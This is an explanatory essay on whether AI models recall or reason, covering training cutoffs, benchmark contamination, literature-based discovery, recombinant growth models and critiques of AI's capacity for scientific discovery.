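# Knowledge versus reasoning in forecasts of AI discovery and risk

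## What do "knowledge" and "reasoning" mean, and why would a forecast depend on them?

Large language models are computer programs that answer requests in text, code or mathematics. Developers build them by training on a vast body of writing, most of it by people. When a model gets something right, it may be repeating or rearranging what people already wrote, or it may be working out an answer that nobody wrote. This matters for forecasts because people who think models only rearrange existing writing tend to expect little new science and few new dangers from them, while people who think models reason tend to expect plenty of both.

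### How a model learns, and when it stops

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training a model. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. With text, the model predicts what comes next, and when the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does little except continue whatever text it receives.

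Post-training makes the base model useful. Part of it rewards the model for answers that people like, and another part rewards it for correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. The second part requires a verifier, which is any procedure that can easily and reliably check whether an answer is right, such as a program that checks proofs or a set of tests for a piece of code. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics, code and science. "Trained on human text" therefore describes pre-training well but post-training only partly, because a model rewarded for passing a test can earn that reward with any answer that passes, even if nobody has written it down before.

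Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the overview page for one of the company's models, lists a release date of September 1, 2026 and training data up to June 2026. The simplest way to check whether a model is remembering a result is to compare its cutoff with the date the result first appeared. A model whose data stop in June cannot have memorised a result from August, though it may still find the result if it can search the web. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of the ways tests of AI go wrong, gives the example of a model asked to predict, from historical evidence, which gene causes something. If the training data run past the gene's discovery, the model is remembering the answer rather than predicting it.

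A model's knowledge cutoff is hard to date precisely. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular resource often ends at a very different date from the official cutoff, partly because snapshots of the web contain old pages. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its comparison of models gives February 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, while its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Asking the model doesn't settle the date either. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's date and April 2024 as the model's own answer. Anyone who wants to rule out memory has to use the latest available date, and preferably leave a margin after it.

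### Recall, reasoning, recombination and conceptual novelty

Recorded knowledge, or the record, is everything already written down somewhere, including facts, methods and arguments. A given model may have trained on only part of it.

Recall is producing an answer that was in the training data, word for word or reworded. For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a person who had never seen the term could not derive it from the question.

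Reasoning is reaching an answer that was not in the training data through a chain of steps, wherever the steps come from and however routine they are. For example, chemists use Lipinski's rule of five, a short list of limits on a molecule's weight and other properties, to guess whether a drug will work as a pill. The rule is in textbooks, but the answer for an obscure molecule may not be, and in that case a model has to apply the limits one at a time. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models this task in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. DeepSeek's model got 65% right when it answered directly and 100% when it reasoned first.

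Recombination is making a new result by joining recorded facts or methods that nobody had joined before. The blogger Andy Masley gives a deliberately silly example (Masley, in *ai can obviously create new knowledge*). He asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would equal the cost of renovating Washington's Union Station, and the answer was roughly half a billion. Both prices were on record, but probably nobody had compared them before. The comparison also takes a little reasoning, because it requires division, so recombination and reasoning overlap.

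Conceptual novelty is a new premise, concept or question that the existing framework does not supply. Masley's example is negative numbers. He finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing them if nothing in its training data had hinted that they exist.

These four form a range, and different people draw the borders between them in different places. The philosopher Margaret Boden describes a similar scale for human ideas in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Some ideas combine familiar things, some explore what an existing style of thought allows, and some transform that style, which makes previously unthinkable ideas possible. Boden held that creativity is a matter of degree, and that one should ask how creative an idea is and in what way. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, uses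 the same scheme to sort methods for getting research ideas out of models.

Alan Bundy, commenting on her essay, thought even her three levels were too sharply divided, and used rugby as an example. A team that finds a new tactic is exploring within the rules. The board that rewrites the rules is transforming the game, but it is also exploring within a larger set of considerations about safety and what spectators enjoy. Whether something counts as a new concept therefore depends partly on how large a framework one has in mind. Negative numbers are similarly hard to classify, because, as a reader replied to Masley, people developed the idea gradually.

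The border between recall and reasoning is also gradual. Nwadike and colleagues ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen three school-maths problems of some type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first model may have to search for a solution to the next problem, while the second may need only habit. So the same question can call for reasoning from one model and something close to recall from another. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this gradient with chess positions that ranged from common ones, playable from memory, to entirely novel ones. In the novel positions, base models fell to the level of random play, and all the models proposed illegal moves far more often. Written-out reasoning helped, though each extra bit of it helped less in unfamiliar positions than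 in familiar ones. Newer models may well play better, but classing a model as either remembering or reasoning would still miss this gradual decline.

Some evidence suggests that recall and reasoning are different processes. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling the parts of a model most active during factual recall damaged its factual answers but did not affect its performance on linguistic puzzles, while disabling the parts active during the puzzles did the reverse. The study used only 60 questions, so it is suggestive at best.

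Boden also distinguishes between an idea that is new to the person who has it and an idea that is new in history. If a model derives a theorem that was missing from its training data but was printed in a forgotten journal in 1950, the model has reasoned without adding to science.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both have trained on 70 of the questions and their answers. The answers to the other 30 aren't recorded anywhere. Both models score 80.

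| | Recorded questions (70) | Unrecorded questions (30) | Total | Success on unrecorded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 | 80 | 33% |
| Model B | 56 | 24 | 80 | 80% |

Anyone comparing totals would call this a tie. But a forecaster who wants to know how the models will do on problems nobody has solved should expect about 33% from Model A and 80% from Model B. The total hides this because it is a weighted average:

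*expected score = r × (success on recorded questions) + (1 − r) × (success on unrecorded questions)*

where *r* is the recorded share of the questions. Here *r* is 0.7. On a test with *r* at 0.9, Model A would score about 93 and Model B 80, and Model A would look clearly stronger. If the real work is nine-tenths unrecorded, Model A drops to 40 and Model B stays at 80.

Thirty questions is a small sample, and the 95% margins run from about 19% to 51% for Model A and from 63% to 90% for Model B. More importantly, the prediction only carries over to problems that resemble the 30, which are exam questions, even if unrecorded ones. In 2025, Song and colleagues drew questions from real research projects, and the best score in each of four sciences was between 0.60 and 0.75. A leading model at the time scored 0.86 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stronger models have since replaced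 those, but the same caution applies.

Something like Model A exists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four downloadable base models on 20 benchmarks, or standard tests. After answering a question, some of the models went on to write out other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 96% of one programming test this way. Its average score across the 20 benchmarks was 85.17, the highest of the four. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered that average to 68.55, the lowest of the four, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's only from 77.95 to 76.48. Marking them all wrong is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

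Changing the questions is a fairer method. The same study tested two models as coding agents (systems that carry out a task with software tools) on 89 published tasks, then on altered versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Even if remembered answers explain all of it, both models kept most of their original scores, so neither relies mainly on remembered answers.

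*Unlearning as Ablation* proposes a more direct test: remove a known result from a model, along with the lemmas and paraphrases that would give it away, and see whether the model can derive the result again.

### From a description to a forecast

The argument from "it only knows things" to a forecast has three steps, though people seldom write them out:

1. The model's successes are mostly recall or recombination.
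2. Such a system cannot produce what is not in the record.
3. So it will not make new science, automate research or create novel threats, meaning dangers that nobody has yet described.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, comes close to this in an essay on scientific breakthroughs (Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*). He thinks models mostly do "manifold filling", or filling gaps between things people already know, whereas a breakthrough needs someone like Copernicus who doubts what the textbooks teach. He therefore rejects the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a "compressed 21st century" in which AI delivers a century of discoveries in five to ten years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started from a similar premise when he asked why models with so much in memory had not made a discovery, a much-repeated question that Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s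 Question* (2025) reprints.

The opposite argument has the same shape:

1. The model's successes come from reasoning.
2. A system that reasons can reach what is not in the record.
3. So it will make new science, automate research and create novel threats.

Discussions of knowledge and reasoning in AI forecasts typically start from a claim like the one OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made in April 2025, that top scientists were getting useful novel ideas from the company's latest models. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) treats this claim with some reserve.

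Each step in both arguments can fail without the others failing. Whether a model's successes are mostly recall has to be measured for a particular model on a particular date. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether familiar content sways a model's reasoning over documents, found that direct recall of facts is not the main way memory biases recent models. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematics and science problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not do. Within the year, AI's proofs of open mathematical problems made that judgement out of date. On the other side, ERNIE's score of 85 shows that a high score proves little about reasoning.

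The claim that such a system cannot go beyond the record is true by definition of recall but not of recombination, because joining recorded facts for the first time gives a result that nobody had recorded. RAND's commentary makes the same observation about research, that correct new findings are not terribly hard to produce and the difficulty lies in finding interesting and important ones. This leaves the narrower claim that models cannot produce new concepts, which Masley takes seriously while thinking the broader claim absurd. The optimist's version is also incomplete, because reasoning goes beyond the record only as far as the recorded premises lead, and it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

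The last step treats three kinds of forecast as one. Capability forecasts concern what AI will be able to solve or discover. Conceptual novelty matters a great deal if those discoveries are Wolf's paradigm shifts, but it may hardly matter for most other results. Forecasts about automated research concern how much of scientists' work, including AI researchers' work, machines will take over. Much of that work needs no new concepts, so a model that produces none could still do a large share of it. A model that reasons brilliantly could still fail because it lacks a laboratory or isn't reliable enough to run a long project.

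Risk assessments are the third kind, and a model can do harm through recall alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This threat is already documented, so a model could make it worse without an original idea. Proof that a model only recalls would therefore not be reassuring about this threat, though it would be somewhat reassuring about novel ones.

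## Can combining recorded facts produce new science?

The pessimistic argument depends heavily on its second step, the claim that a system limited to recall and recombination cannot produce anything outside the record. People have been recombining recorded facts for far longer than computers have, so human science is a good place to check the claim.

### Swanson and the unread connection

In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries that were already in print but had gone unnoticed. If some papers show that A changes B, and others show that B changes C, together they suggest that A might change C. But if the two groups don't cite each other and have few readers in common, it's quite possible that nobody has drawn that conclusion. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

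Swanson's best-known case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers clamp shut. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients often had thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood flow more freely and platelets clump less. In 1986, without a laboratory and without treating any patients, Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

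A team at Albany Medical College then ran a trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The researchers gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, cooled their hands in water baths, and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to 47. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took the trial as support for his method.

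The fish oil trial is fairly thin support. Only patients with primary Raynaud's (those with no underlying disease) benefited. In that group, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 patients on fish oil, against 1 of 9 on olive oil. They reported a p-value of 0.05, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16, so chance could easily explain the difference. In their abstract, they justify testing fish oil by its known effects on blood vessels and don't mention Swanson. They may have made the connection independently, in which case it was less hidden than he thought.

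Swanson's other famous case, from 1988, linked migraine to a lack of magnesium through eleven separate connections between the research literatures on each. The later evidence is also mixed. Of two German trials published in 1996, one found that magnesium reduced the number of attacks and the other found no advantage over a placebo.

Even so, Swanson's hypotheses count against the pessimist's second step. He came up with two specific, testable proposals by reading, and they were outside the record because nobody had written them down. Finding out whether they were right required new measurements.

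### Too many combinations

A field with 1,000 ideas contains 499,500 possible pairs and 166,167,000 possible triples, any of which might be another such connection. Someone who judged one combination a minute, day and night, would need just under a year for the pairs and about 316 years for the triples.

Most combinations are worthless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) retells a story in which Paul Romer presented this kind of arithmetic at a seminar and George Akerlof replied that most of the combinations were surely like chicken ice cream.

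*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth around this problem. In the model, researchers make new ideas by crossing old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each cross costs something to develop and may fail, but successful ones can be used in further crosses. The economist Matt Clancy gives a worked example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs work. That adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which add another 61. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, but then the number of untried pairs jumps from under 2 million in the fifth round to over 150 million in the sixth. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have covered only 21 million tests.

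A simplified version of the model fits on one line:

*useful new ideas per year = p × (C or T, whichever is smaller)*

Here *C* is the number of untried combinations, *T* is the number that researchers can afford to test in a year, and *p* is the share that work. Early on, *C* is smaller than *T*, and growth accelerates because every success creates more combinations to try. But combinations multiply faster than any budget that grows by a steady percentage, so *C* eventually overtakes *T*. After that, progress depends on *T* and *p*, and extra ideas make no difference. Weitzman's main result is therefore that the capacity to process ideas into usable form limits growth in the long run, because the supply of possible ideas is practically endless.

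The model leaves *p* largely unspecified, and it could rise or fall over time. Jones studies a related problem in which combinations vary in quality and people use only the best one found so far. If researchers have tried *K* combinations at random, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in *K*. Random recombination therefore soon becomes impractical, and someone has to discard nearly all the combinations without testing them.

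The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought his own mind worked this way. In a passage that *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes, he says that barren combinations never come to the inventor's mind, and he compares the inventor to an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

A model trained on most of the scientific record can produce plenty of combinations, so forecasters should ask how well it picks the promising ones and how easily somebody can test them. A verifier makes such a difference in mathematics because it makes that testing easy.

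Recombination is also a large part of ordinary invention. Jones cites research finding that about half of US patents from the 1800s combined known technologies in a new way, as do more than three-quarters of recent ones. A machine that could only recombine known technologies would still be doing the kind of work behind most patented inventions.

### Do unusual combinations make better science?

Patents are often minor, so a pessimist could accept all of this and still say that important science comes from somewhere else. Two large citation studies are relevant to this objection, though their results seem to conflict at first.

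Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cited the two together with how often they would by chance. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and alongside *Life Sciences* far less often. The researchers then asked which papers became hits, meaning that they reached the top 5% by citations within eight years. For papers from the 1990s, the hit rates were:

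| | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly very conventional pairs | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional pairs overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that were thoroughly conventional apart from a few odd combinations were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Only 6.7% of papers were of this kind. If citations are a fair guide to importance, this pattern makes it hard to argue that recombination yields only minor work. It doesn't prove that odd combinations cause success, since strong teams may produce more of both.

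Citations may not be a fair guide, though. Scientists can cite a paper thousands of times because it extends a popular idea. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, and again in *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), used a measure meant to detect papers that replace older ones:

*D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)*

For a given paper, *a* counts later papers that cite it without citing its references, *b* counts those that cite both, and *c* counts those that cite only the references. If the counts are 60, 20 and 20, *D* is 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because later biologists cited it without citing the work it had replaced. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores slightly below zero.

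Across 41 million papers, those with more unusual combinations tended to have a lower *D*. Li and colleagues conclude that recombination mostly extends dominant ideas, while breakthroughs replace them and usually come from within the same topic. They compare combining distant ideas to building a television into a microwave, which would be new but replace neither appliance. They also expect current AI, which they consider powerful at recombining ideas, to reinforce prevailing ones.

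Their strongest-looking evidence is a comparison of 2,461 pairs of versions of the same paper. When the later version combined more distant sources, its *D* tended to fall. But later versions often have much longer reference lists. One conference paper with 11 references became a journal article with 47. Each added reference gives later authors another chance to cite something on the list, which tends to lower *D* whatever the paper combines. An alternative measure of novelty doesn't solve this, because it takes the greatest distance between any two fields a paper cites, and adding references can increase that distance but not reduce it. The researchers argue that *D* depends almost entirely on a paper's most-cited reference, which would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

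Their own list of breakthroughs is also less one-sided than their conclusion. They scored 17 different papers chosen by scientists or by the editors of *Nature*, and 8 of them (47%) count as unusual combinations, compared with about 41% of all papers from the 1980s and 1990s in Uzzi's data. The sample is too small to settle much, but it gives no sign that unusual combinations are rarer among breakthroughs.

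The two studies can both be right, since a paper can attract many citations without replacing earlier work. Neither shows that breakthroughs come from outside recorded knowledge. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. Their evidence is about how far apart the combined ideas are, and a scientist or a model can also combine closely related ideas within a single field.

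### Turing's seven references

Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers is hard to classify as either recombination or real novelty. It laid the foundations of computer science, yet according to Li and colleagues it cited only an article by Kurt Gödel, two by Alonzo Church, one by Stephen Kleene, and three textbooks. These were standard reading for a young logician, and the paper scores as highly conventional.

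One of the textbooks, by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, discussed a famous question. Is there a mechanical procedure that can decide whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic? Turing showed that there isn't, roughly as follows:

1. He defined computation as what a simple machine can do by following a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape.
2. He turned each table into a number, much as Gödel had turned formulas into numbers.
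3. He designed a single machine that could imitate any other, given its number.
4. He supposed that some machine could tell which machines would go on printing digits for ever. Using Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, he derived a contradiction, so no such machine can exist.
5. He showed that a procedure for Hilbert's question would make such a machine possible, so there is no such procedure either.

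The numbering and the diagonal argument were already on record, and Turing recombined them with the question about logic. Designing the imitating machine took a great deal of reasoning. His definition of computation is harder to classify. It looks like conceptual novelty, because none of his seven sources defined computation by what a machine could do. But parts of it were familiar. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums by following instructions, and Turing modelled his machine on a person working with pencil and paper.

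In Margaret Boden's terms, Turing's paper was partly *combinational* in how he made it and *transformational* in its effect on the subject, with much *exploratory* work in between. Her categories work better as descriptions of aspects of a discovery than as a way to sort discoveries into types.

Her distinction between what is new to a person and what is new in history also separates the paper's contributions. Turing reached the negative answer to Hilbert's question independently, but Church had already published it when Turing submitted his paper. The answer was therefore new to Turing but not to history, while the imitating machine was new to both. Emil Post, who did not know of Turing's work, described a very similar model of computation in the same year. When two people reach nearly the same concept separately, it was probably within reach of someone who knew the existing work.

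The history of natural selection is similar. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the idea independently after reading Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food. Patrick Matthew had published a version of it in an appendix to an 1831 book about timber for warships. Darwin also used what breeders knew about selecting animals, and as Uzzi and colleagues point out, he opened *On the Origin of Species* with that familiar material. But he and Wallace had also spent years observing plants and animals, and much of what they saw was not in any book.

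Lists of ingredients like these have a hindsight problem. Historians can pick Malthus out of everything Darwin read because they know which idea succeeded, but Darwin had to recognize that Malthus's idea was useful before he knew where it would lead.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, tested something closer to Darwin's position. They used a language model to identify, for each of 1,386 papers from 2024, the research question, some background and the two or three earlier papers that had inspired the main hypothesis. Then they gave other models the question and 75 candidate papers, including the real inspirations. When GPT-4o could keep only three candidates, it kept about 46% of the real inspirations, compared with 4% for random picking. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o, which is now old. Still, the test was much easier than research, because somebody had already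 narrowed millions of papers down to 75.

### What "mere recombination" rules out

If a model can only recombine existing pieces, the limits on what it can discover depend on the size of those pieces. If they are words, there is no such limit, because every scientific paper ever written is a recombination of words. If they are whole published findings and methods, some discoveries are out of reach. A system that only joined those could not have produced Turing's definition of computation, unless the everyday work of people who calculated by hand counts as one of the pieces.

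A forecaster who means the larger pieces can reasonably argue against expecting new concepts. In 2025, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* classed most methods for getting ideas from models as combinational or exploratory and called transformational creativity "still elusive". Even if that remains true, models could still produce hypotheses like Swanson's, most patentable inventions, and proofs that apply a known method to a problem where nobody had tried it.

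The need for new measurements is a firmer limit, and it applies to reasoning as well as to recombination. Swanson could not have learned from reading how long a patient's fingers would tolerate cold water. The Albany team tested this with 32 volunteers over 17 weeks, and the answer was still uncertain. Even if a machine produced a thousand equally plausible hypotheses in an afternoon, each would still need its own trial.

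## What are the arguments that AI trained on the record cannot discover?

A machine that only recombines known ideas could apparently produce hypotheses like Swanson's and many patents. There are nevertheless several well-known arguments that AI models will discover nothing, or nothing important. Four of them come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, and Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

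Some premises of these arguments are about architecture, meaning what a program built this way could ever do. Others are about how developers trained models at the time, or how people used them. A forecaster should separate the two kinds, because training and use can change within months.

### Patel's missing connections

Patel's question about why models had discovered nothing contains an argument:

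1. Models have memorised nearly everything people have written.
2. A moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice new connections, such as two known facts about a symptom that together suggest a cure.
3. Models have not made a single connection that led to a discovery.
4. So models lack something that people have.

Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, repeats a reply from 2023 that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 the blog expressed less confidence in that reply.

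The reply works only if whoever asks has some idea of which facts to connect. Having a model consider every pair among a million facts would cost about $500 million, at a tenth of a cent per pair. Patel's second premise has a similar problem. Nobody has ever memorised that much, so nobody knows what such a person would notice. Swanson found his connections by searching for them, and a person with a perfect memory might have to search too.

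The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, thinks the missing ingredient is a search of this kind. People's minds wander, and now and then an idle thought connects two things they learned years apart. A model does nothing between requests. Gwern proposes a loop to make up for this:

1. A program picks two stored facts at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
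3. A second model acts as a critic and scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program stores the good results, so that it can combine them with other facts later.

Gwern puts the extra expense of searching for connections at up to 20 times the cost of ordinary use, based on a rough guess about human brains. Few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight. On this view, models failed to make connections partly because nobody had paid for the search.

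Gwern also suggests that models can't learn from experience, because developers freeze the strengths of their internal connections after training. Gwern knows of no person with this kind of amnesia who came up with a major new idea. Patel moved towards a similar view. In an essay quoted in *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), he blames the slow spread of AI in large companies on models' lack of fundamental capabilities, and the blogger calls the problem architectural. But Gwern points out that developers could keep training a model while people use it. Freezing is mostly a choice about how to run a model, though it would be hard to change cheaply.

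The third premise is now false. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) mentions a case closer to Patel's medical example, in which an AI system called Co-Scientist produced hypotheses and laboratory experiments later confirmed some of its predictions. Patel's argument was decent evidence that people chatting with the models of 2023 were not getting discoveries out of them, but it was never good evidence that models couldn't make any.

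### Wolf's obedient students

Wolf argues from his own career. He was a straight-A student who could guess what examiners would ask, and he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He concluded that the skill of answering questions, which makes a good student, is different from what makes a great scientist, which is asking questions nobody else has thought of and doubting what everybody believes. Developers train and test models on questions with known answers. Wolf argues that the resulting models will be like very good students, able to fill gaps in existing knowledge without overturning any of it.

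The premise about training is fairly strong. A verifier can reward a model for a correct proof, but no verifier can easily check whether a question was worth asking. But the premise is about incentives. Wolf's prediction assumes that current trends continue, and he wants researchers to find ways to reward models for challenging their training data. Nothing in his essay implies that a language model could never do so.

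Wolf's premise about how breakthroughs happen is weaker, as his example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR shows. Biologists noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 but only showed in 2007 that they serve as an immune system. Five years later, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues found that a strand of RNA guides the cutting, and proposed using this to edit genes, which other biologists were already doing with clumsier tools. Wolf instead says that biologists had known about the immune system since the 1980s, and that Doudna and Charpentier then saw it could do something quite different. Their discovery required a new measurement and a known goal, but nobody had to decide that the textbooks were wrong.

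Even Copernicus had a precedent for putting the sun at the centre. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed it some 1,800 years earlier, and Copernicus knew of him. The record that models are trained on contains a lot of dissent as well as the majority view.

A model could also easily question every sentence in a physics textbook. Nearly all of these doubts would be worthless, so the hard part is picking the one worth years of work. The same selection problem limits recombination, and Wolf doesn't show that models are worse at selection than people are.

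The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him on his own terms. In a postscript, he predicts that AI will soon find at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs, and says that this wouldn't count as a paradigm shift. He says the same about "move 37", a famously surprising move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against one of the world's best Go players. He thinks an Einstein of Go would have invented the game. He repeated this comparison a few months later, according to Fortune (2025).

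Wolf also wrote that models had generated no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but that claim, like Patel's third premise, no longer holds. This leaves his forecast that models trained as they were in 2025 won't produce paradigm shifts, which he thinks happen once or twice a year at most. That may well be right, but it's a much narrower claim than "AI won't make discoveries". He also calls the rest of science "mostly noise", yet ordinary research has produced drugs that people rely on.

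### Chollet on skill and efficiency

Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played 500 games and the other 5 million. If both take up an unfamiliar game and get 500 rounds of practice, the first person will probably do far better. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency at acquiring new skills. With enough training data, a developer can make a model skilled at almost any particular task, so high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence. Since research consists of unfamiliar tasks, he has long doubted that models with a lot of skill acquired this way would get far in it.

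Chollet turned this idea into a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, which the ARC Prize foundation now runs. In the early versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now stresses solving problems efficiently and adapting on the fly. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, and must find out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take on their first try. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as people do.

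The best model score on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That was with ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it sees, which tools it has and what it can carry over from one step to the next. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tripled its score when the company let it keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history when that grew too long.

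Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, in which a model writes its theory of the game as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games when run in the ordinary way and 95.35% with Schema. The second score is slightly inflated, because the researchers reran the games the model did badly on with more reasoning and kept the better result. But the weights (the connection strengths set in training) were the same in both cases, so most of the model's apparent limit came from how people were running it.

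Chollet's supporters can answer that people designed Schema and gave the model a good part of the scientific method. They can also say that counting moves in a game leaves out the vast amount of text and practice the model was trained on beforehand, while a person who plays well has read far less. Both points are fair, and models probably still need more data than people to acquire most skills.

Chollet's distinction doesn't imply that models can't discover things. An inefficient learner needs more examples or more attempts to make a discovery, which may hardly matter where a verifier can check many attempts quickly. It matters much more in fields where data are scarce and each experiment takes months. The distinction is therefore a sound warning about what scores mean, and a reason to expect faster progress in some fields than in others.

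### Zahavy's jump

Zahavy's argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) concerns a case with hardly any relevant data. In a 1952 letter, Albert Einstein drew a diagram of how science works. In it, a scientist starts from experience, jumps to axioms, deduces their consequences, and checks these against experience. Einstein thought no logical path led from experience to the axioms. Zahavy argues that language models can handle the deduction but are structurally incapable of the jump.

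He describes the jump with a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from the bag. So they are white. |
| Induction | Cases and results | A rule | Every handful from this bag has been white. So all the beans in it are white. |
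| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule | There are white beans on the table. All the beans in this bag are white. So these probably came from the bag. |

Abduction means proposing a hypothesis to explain something surprising. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Much abduction is routine, as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits the symptoms. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that models can do this routine kind, but thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has ever put into words.

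His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The argument runs as follows:

1. The theory rests on new principles, above all the equivalence principle. This states that inside a small sealed room, no experiment can distinguish gravity from acceleration.
2. Induction could not have supplied that principle, because the data gave almost no sign that anything was wrong with Newton's theory.
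3. Deduction could not have supplied it, because an axiom is where deduction starts.
4. Einstein reached it by abduction, using imagined physical experience.
5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they can't make such a jump.

The second premise relies on models learning by correcting wrong predictions, so they have little to learn from when there is hardly any error. Newton's theory had passed nearly every test for two centuries. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun was shifting by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicted. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy was roughly one part in 12.5 million of the angle it travelled.

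Astronomers explained Mercury's unexpected motion by supposing that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on it. This was a sensible guess, since the same reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846. Zahavy thinks, probably correctly, that a machine built to reduce errors would also have added a planet rather than revise the theory of space and time.

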